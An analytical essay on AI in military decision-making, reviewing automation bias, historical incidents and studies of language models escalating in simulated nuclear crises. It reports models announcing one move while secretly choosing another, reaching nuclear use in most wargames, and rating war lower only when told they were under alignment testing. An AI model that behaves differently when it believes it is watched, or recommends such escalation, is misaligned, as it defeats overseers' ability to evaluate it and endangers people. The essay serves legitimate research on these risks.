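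*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. The middle two rows of the table cover the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Young public |
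|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept their answer after correct AI advice, share of all AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They switched answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps. But the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. The gap between the two groups remained in a statistical model that allowed for practice scores and AI background.

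Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 44 percent is probably misleading, because it seems to be based partly on rounds in which a cadet had already chosen the same right answer as the AI and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 rounds with AI advice, which is close to the 516 in the paper.

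Better evidence of distrust comes from a study in which researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *AI for Military Support*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), reproduces the study's summary. The personnel showed strong algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust), especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the software's reasoning reduced the aversion. A targeting aid mostly recommends targets, so distrust of it probably leads to fewer strikes, and explanations that increase trust could lead to more.

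Senior officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions also seems to depend on technical, operational and oversight considerations. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports this finding from an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey measured attitudes, which may change under pressure.

Whether bias or aversion does more harm depends on how often the software errs compared with its users. In an invented example, a crew working alone mistakes 30 of 1,000 harmless aircraft for attackers, and the software independently mislabels 10. The crew follows the software in 18 percent of cases where only the software is wrong, and overrules it in half of the cases where only the crew is wrong. Together they misidentify about 17 aircraft, 15 of them because the crew ignored correct advice. If the software mislabels 100 aircraft instead, the total rises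 to 34, more than the 30 the crew would misidentify alone.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner as it climbed and picked up its civilian transponder code. But an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport as the airliner moved away, and he also reported a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it, and others called out that the aircraft was descending while their displays showed it climbing. The airliner didn't answer radio warnings, and the captain fired about seven minutes after takeoff.

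Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Their claim goes further than the US Navy's investigation. The crew identified the contact themselves, and there is no sign that they saw a correct label and overruled it. They misread their displays under stress while expecting an attack.

It is also not a clear case of automation bias, although the crew trusted one reading, the military code, too much. They had accurate data but interpreted it to fit what they expected, so it did not prevent the error. Software that flagged the climb and the civilian code might have helped, but the crew might not have looked at it during a gunfight.

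### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites signalled one American missile launch, then four more. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently set off the alarm. Petrov later said that he had expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and that he hadn't fully trusted the new system.

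Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine's warning. "Easily" may be too strong, because Petrov could not order a launch. His superiors would have had to believe the warning too, and Soviet ground radars would soon have shown no missiles. Still, by not trusting the warning, he prevented the first step towards a mistaken launch.

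Petrov's case shows that a person can resist automation bias under extreme pressure, but not how often people do. We remember him because he was right, but an officer who dismissed a warning of a real attack would have shown the same independence. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 2026 journal roundtable on emerging technologies, describes another error that a person caught. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear at a base in Minnesota set off an intruder alert, and the wrong alarm sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin, announcing that war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

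Petrov's scepticism also made statistical sense. Imagine a system that detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is genuine only about 1 percent of the time. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 100, the same alarm is genuine 91 percent of the time, and a reasonable officer would believe it. Leaders who overestimate the chance of an attack will also believe false alarms.

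Horowitz sees two ways AI could remove this safeguard. A government that trusts its warning software completely might cut the number of watch officers or leave them out of the process. Or the officers might stay but leave the judgement to the software.

### The Hoover wargames

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has led a series of games about AI in a crisis between the United States and China. Hoover's briefing for players, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), describes an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. Chinese militia boats manoeuvre dangerously around the ships and fire on a helicopter. The American commander asks permission to switch on an AI system that links all the ships' defences, sorts friend from foe and chooses which targets to engage first. The system can fire by itself or leave the final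 decision to a person. According to the briefing, full autonomy would raise combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent.

Players act as senior officials advising the president, whose priorities are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The organisers vary the system's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second move, whatever the players recommended, the system misfires and kills Chinese militia members. China then either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo.

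The expanded version of *Human vs. Machine*, which Schneider co-wrote, covers 214 players in 48 teams. China's behaviour had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training did not. Teams also tended to stick with their initial approach. Of the teams that acted aggressively in the first move, 94 percent did so again in the second, compared with 65 percent of those that had begun by trying to calm the crisis.

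With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the game could reliably detect only large effects, such as a rise from 50 to 85 percent in the share of teams choosing an action, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of accuracy. Every team had the AI system, so the game can't show whether having it made teams more aggressive.

Schneider's preliminary finding, given in a Hoover Institution interview after about 300 people had played, was that players generally didn't trust the AI and preferred some human control even if it reduced effectiveness. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account of playing the Chinese side, similarly reports that every group kept a person in charge of firing, however dangerous the crisis became. The script had the system kill American troops anyway, so the game can't test whether human control prevents accidents.

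Schneider's earlier games suggest the opposite. Among the 580 players, some teams received a cyber weapon against an enemy's nuclear command system. *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* reports that players routinely overestimated such weapons, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely, and that those with little nuclear expertise were most prone to this. The briefing had warned that the effects were uncertain, but players ignored the warning because the weapon seemed to offer a way out of a hopeless position. People may likewise set aside their distrust of AI when it recommends something they already want to do.

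A smaller pair of games, which CSIS ran in 2023, tested whether a rival's AI makes people more aggressive. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, faced a fictional nuclear-armed rival. Only some knew how advanced its AI was. Knowing this made no significant difference to the players' first response, and over 60 percent in each group combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. Those who didn't know put more effort into contacting the rival. With so few players, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

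### More time or less?

*Introduction* argues that new technologies could make escalation more or less likely. They shorten crises and flood leaders with data, and people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. But satellites can give leaders earlier warning, and AI can help them pick out the important signals.

The two arguments concern different parts of a simple sum:

time to decide = time until the deadline − time spent on detection and analysis

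If an attack would arrive in 30 minutes and analysis takes 12, leaders have 18 minutes to decide. Software that cuts the analysis to four minutes gives them 26. If the rival's software also cuts the attack's arrival time from 30 minutes to 20, the leaders have 16 minutes, less than they had before either side adopted AI.

One side's faster software can thus leave the other side less time to decide. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear policy scholar quoted in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, imagines that the United States fails to launch a conventionally armed long-range missile at a Chinese target, and AI battle-management software reassigns the strike to a submarine just off China's coast. China might then have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether the attack was nuclear.

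Many incidents have no such deadline. A government that loses a ship or an aircraft can usually wait, and slow analysis has sometimes helped keep the peace, as it did after the *Cheonan* sank. Investigators took two months to blame North Korea, and software that identified the culprit in a day would have removed that pause. But faster analysis after the false report from the Gulf of Tonkin might have stopped President Johnson from bombing North Vietnam, if he had been willing to listen.

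### What militaries were using in 2026

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps people find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, about 20 people using it in an American army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders seem to have used at least some of the time saved to strike more targets.

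Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to approve a target from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the operators may have been following orders, and training them to resist automation bias would not have changed the outcome.

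*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the US defence secretary has called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed". The organisation wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement. During the Iran war, an American targeting mistake killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* says it isn't clear whether AI played a part.

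These accounts all concern targeting in wars that had already begun, after leaders had decided to use force. The closest example of advice on a wider decision comes from the general who commands US forces in South Korea, who told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions.

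## Do language models escalate in simulated crises?

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used nuclear weapons in almost every game of one crisis simulation but almost never chose a major attack in another. The same researcher designed both simulations, and one model took part in both, so the rules and wording of a simulation seem to matter at least as much as the model. Neither result therefore shows how often a model would recommend force after a real shootdown or collision.

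### How a simulated crisis works

The researcher gives a model a brief describing the country it leads or advises, that country's aims and forces, and what its rival has just done. The model then picks from a fixed list of actions. In a game with several turns, software works out the consequences, adds them to the brief and prompts the model again. The researcher then scores the actions or records the most violent one.

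*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, in which one language model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular crisis. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, and a language model summarized the results for the next day's brief.

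Each action was scored from −2 for a peaceful step, such as opening peace talks, to 60 for a nuclear attack, so one nuclear attack offsets 30 peace offers. A country that is mildly hostile every day can also have the same average score as one that is peaceful for 13 days and launches a missile on the 14th.

All five models in Rivera's study escalated at the start, then followed no predictable pattern. Even so, peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated the most.

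*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in the Hoover Institution's game about a carrier group near Taiwan. The models and experts broadly agreed on the overall approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices.

### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions, adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

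In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the rung for limited nuclear use. This count may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the higher rungs are only threats of a larger attack. Payne reports three occasions when a model made such a threat although the nuclear threshold had not been crossed.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game, to imitate accidents, sometimes replaced an action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical nuclear strikes in the other.

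No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options. A player choosing at random would have picked one about every fourth turn. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but civilian deaths did not count against either side. A player that made a concession would have lost ground unless its rival conceded at least as much.

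The rules may also explain why nuclear threats rarely worked, since backing down was usually a losing move in this game. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Given the rules, this may not be evidence for the spiral model of conflict, in which threats provoke the other side.

### What a few words can change

Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera's game, without a crisis at the start, on Mistral-7B, a small model. With the default settings, about one action in 400 was nuclear. Eight countries took about 32 actions each in each game, so there were about two nuclear actions for every three games. The rate looks much higher when we count by game than by action, much as the rate of war depends on whether we count incidents or disputes.

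The researchers then tried to reduce the model's escalation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated the nuclear actions. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

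Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin, since they tested one model and ran each version ten times. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well. If adding a sentence or two can make a model escalate less, different wording can presumably make it escalate more.

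*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also builds military planning software. They wrote 76 escalation scenarios, each with five options adapted from the hostility levels in the dispute data: no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 237,000 answers on escalation.

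The models threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent. Picking options at random would give 20 percent for each. The models strongly avoided nuclear use, but GLM-4.7, which threatened it most often, did so about as often as chance.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked the same question twice could be advised to threaten nuclear war the first time but not the second.

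The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. They chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent of the time for the United States. This difference may not reflect bias, because states have different nuclear policies, and the models' responses sometimes cited these.

The language a model reasons in can change its choice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, so launching guaranteed a win. In a version where the state would have won anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 12 of 30 runs in English, but never in Japanese.

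To check whether the translation was responsible, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model had to reason in. The launch rate was 93 percent with reasoning in English and 37 percent with reasoning in Japanese. But the instruction to reason in English had raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, although it contained nothing about strategy.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. If models can also recognize a test without being told, they may use force more readily in real work than in an experiment.

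The facts in the brief also affect what a model recommends. In an earlier experiment, Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, collected 64,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini about whether to order an invasion. Strong domestic support raised the model's willingness to invade by 26 points, and good odds of victory raised it by 23. Each negative consequence, including civilian deaths and economic damage, had less than half as much effect. A staff officer who gave such a model an overconfident forecast of victory would probably get a more warlike recommendation.

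### Why the results conflict

Six months before his paper on the nuclear games, Payne (2025) published *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, in which five models chose between negotiating, matching the rival's move and escalating. In three English-language scenarios, they chose to escalate only once in 720 valid decisions.

| | 2025 experiment | 2026 games |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A rival occupies disputed islands or border land, or restricts trade | Nuclear powers compete over alliances, resources or survival |
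| Menu | 3 options, none of them nuclear | 30 options, 10 of them nuclear |
| Length | One decision | Up to 40 turns, or a deadline of 12 to 20 |
| Reward for restraint | A guaranteed gain | Usually a loss of territory to a more violent rival |
| Result | "Escalate" chosen once in 720 decisions | Nuclear-use rung or higher in 20 of 21 games |

Claude Sonnet 4 chose to escalate at most once in the English scenarios of 2025, but it reached the nuclear-use rung or higher 86 percent of the time in the 2026 games. Since the same model behaved so differently, differences between models can't be the whole explanation for the different results.

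Part of the disagreement is over what counts as escalation. In the 2025 maritime scenario, "escalate" meant a military operation with overwhelming force, while "match" meant sending a proportional naval force to challenge the rival. Many governments would regard sending that force as escalation too. Across the maritime and border scenarios, the models chose to match in 277 of 483 decisions, or 57 percent, using the military but stopping short of a major attack.

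The payoffs in the 2025 experiment gave them no reason to go further. Negotiating secured half a point for certain, matching offered a 50 percent chance of one point, and escalating offered a 25 percent chance of two. The average gain was the same:

1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

A risk-averse model would negotiate, and one with some tolerance for risk would match. In the 2026 games, more violent actions usually brought larger gains.

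Deadlines may have pushed the models further. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-use rung or higher in one of six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight in games with one. A player that is losing just before the end risks little by gambling, because the game will stop before the longer-term consequences arrive.

However, the stories in the deadline games were also more extreme. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the regime's survival was at stake and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. To do that, he would have to run the same story with and without a deadline.

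Threatening language alone seems to have a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose by at most 8 percentage points. Their questions had no scores or deadlines, which suggests that the rules of Payne's games mattered more than the dramatic wording of his prompts.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, and its results show how much the design matters:

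| Experiment | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne's games, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of appearances |
| Payne's games, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | Final move of a board game, with no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |

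The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a long game and only one in a single question. Payne's figures also include the two rungs that are only threats. But differences in counting could not turn a rate under 2 percent for a single decision into one of at least 93 percent. Touchent's game made launching the winning move, attached no penalty to it, and did not mention civilians.

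Language also affected the 2025 experiment. When Payne translated the border scenario into French, the models chose to escalate in 12 of 245 decisions, compared with none of 240 in English. In Touchent's game, by contrast, French made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less likely to launch when its side was already winning, so models are not consistently more peaceful in one language than another.

### What carries over to real incidents

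The share of simulated games that escalate depends on how many games of each kind researchers choose to run, so it is not a base rate. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-use rung or higher in nine of its 14 games in Payne's simulations, or 64 percent. If nine-tenths of its games had had no deadline, and its rates with and without a deadline had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 25 percent. Neither figure measures how often real crises have deadlines. The data on real crises, by contrast, are meant to include every crisis that occurred.

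Most of the scenarios also begin at a level of conflict that the great majority of real incidents never reach. In Jensen and colleagues' worked example, conventional strikes have already destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. Chupilkin's 2025 scenarios start with a finished plan for military intervention, and Touchent's start with nuclear weapons armed after nine rounds of escalation. A model's choice in such a situation is poor evidence of what it would recommend after two ships collide.

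The Hoover game is the closest to an ordinary incident because it begins with militia boats harassing American ships. Lamparth's comparison is therefore more relevant here than the nuclear games, even though the models it tested are now old. But the game covers only one scenario, in which a carrier group is already close to Taiwan.

The menus leave out much of what governments do after an incident, such as waiting for an investigation, asking the other side for an explanation or consulting allies before deciding anything. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by proposing diplomacy with force in reserve.

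An escalation ladder based on weapons can also miss other kinds of escalation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models and recorded what the models attacked. All three sometimes chose civilian targets, and the average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Morgan and colleagues call it political escalation when a side loosens the rules that protect civilians, which can happen without any change in the weapons used.

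Rankings of models don't transfer well between studies either. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models in Payne's games without a deadline, but it was among the most ready to launch in Touchent's games. Models also change quickly. Payne published his results in February 2026, and by September Chupilkin was testing newer models from the same three companies.

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's advice, and this is probably the finding that applies best outside the experiments. It appeared in single questions and long games, with many models and several kinds of change. Most of these experiments, though, had the model choose what to do. Drinkall describes an American military project called Thunderforge, which uses language models to draft plans and test them in automated wargames. People can reject or rewrite these drafts, so a violent recommendation may not be carried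 out.

### A study that starts with a shootdown

A more useful experiment would begin with a missile crew shooting down a patrol aircraft near a disputed border. Officers and models would get the same brief, which would omit facts a real government wouldn't yet know, such as whether the aircraft had crossed the border and who had ordered the shot. They would choose from the same list of responses, including waiting, asking for an explanation and protesting, or write their own. Reviewers would grade the written answers without knowing whether an officer or a model wrote them.

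The researchers would randomly vary whether the aircraft had a crew and whether anyone died. None of the experiments above reports this comparison, although it matters for remote-controlled restraint. Lin-Greenberg's officers were far less willing to strike back after a drone was lost than after a pilot died. If a model recommended strikes equally often in both cases, following its advice could remove some of that restraint.

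The prompts would need to vary too. Half could include a deadline, with everything else unchanged, and some could tell the model it was in a test. The researchers should award points for territory only if they gave officers the same incentive.

Detecting a difference between a 20 percent strike rate among officers and 40 percent among models would take about 80 independent cases in each group. Running a model thousands of times is cheap, but answers about the same incident are not independent. Suppose a model gives 50 answers on each of 20 incidents, and the correlation between answers on the same incident is 0.5. By the formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 answers are worth

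1,000 ÷ [1 + (50 − 1) × 0.5] ≈ 39

independent cases. Ten answers on each of 100 incidents would be worth about 180. It would therefore be better to write more incidents than to ask about the same ones more often. Jensen and colleagues have written many scenarios but have no human answers, and they recommend collecting some from experts.

A second group of officers would see the model's recommendation before choosing. If h is the share of officers who would strike without advice, m is the share of cases in which the model recommends a strike, and w is the share of officers who simply follow it, the expected strike rate is

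(1 − w) × h + w × m

If officers deciding alone would strike in 20 percent of crises, a model advises striking in 40 percent, and officers follow its advice 25 percent of the time, the strike rate rises only to 25 percent. This assumes that officers are equally likely to follow advice to strike and advice to wait. Comparing officers who receive the model's advice with officers who don't would measure the effect without that assumption.

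An opposing team of people should then respond to the choices over several moves. Otherwise the study would measure only the first reaction, as Lin-Greenberg's games did. The later moves would show whether a strike ended the exchange or a protest led to another shootdown.

Researchers could also compare models with real governments. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares models' actions with those of states in superpower territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015. But the models and the governments faced different situations. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving a model the facts of an old crisis, but the model's training data probably includes how that crisis ended.

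Incidents that happened after a model's training cutoff avoid this problem. A researcher could give the model only what Washington knew when it lost the MQ-1 in May 2026 and the Apache in June, then compare the model's advice with the strikes that followed. Two cases from one war aren't enough to estimate a rate, so the researcher would have to keep adding incidents as they happened, including those where nobody fired back.
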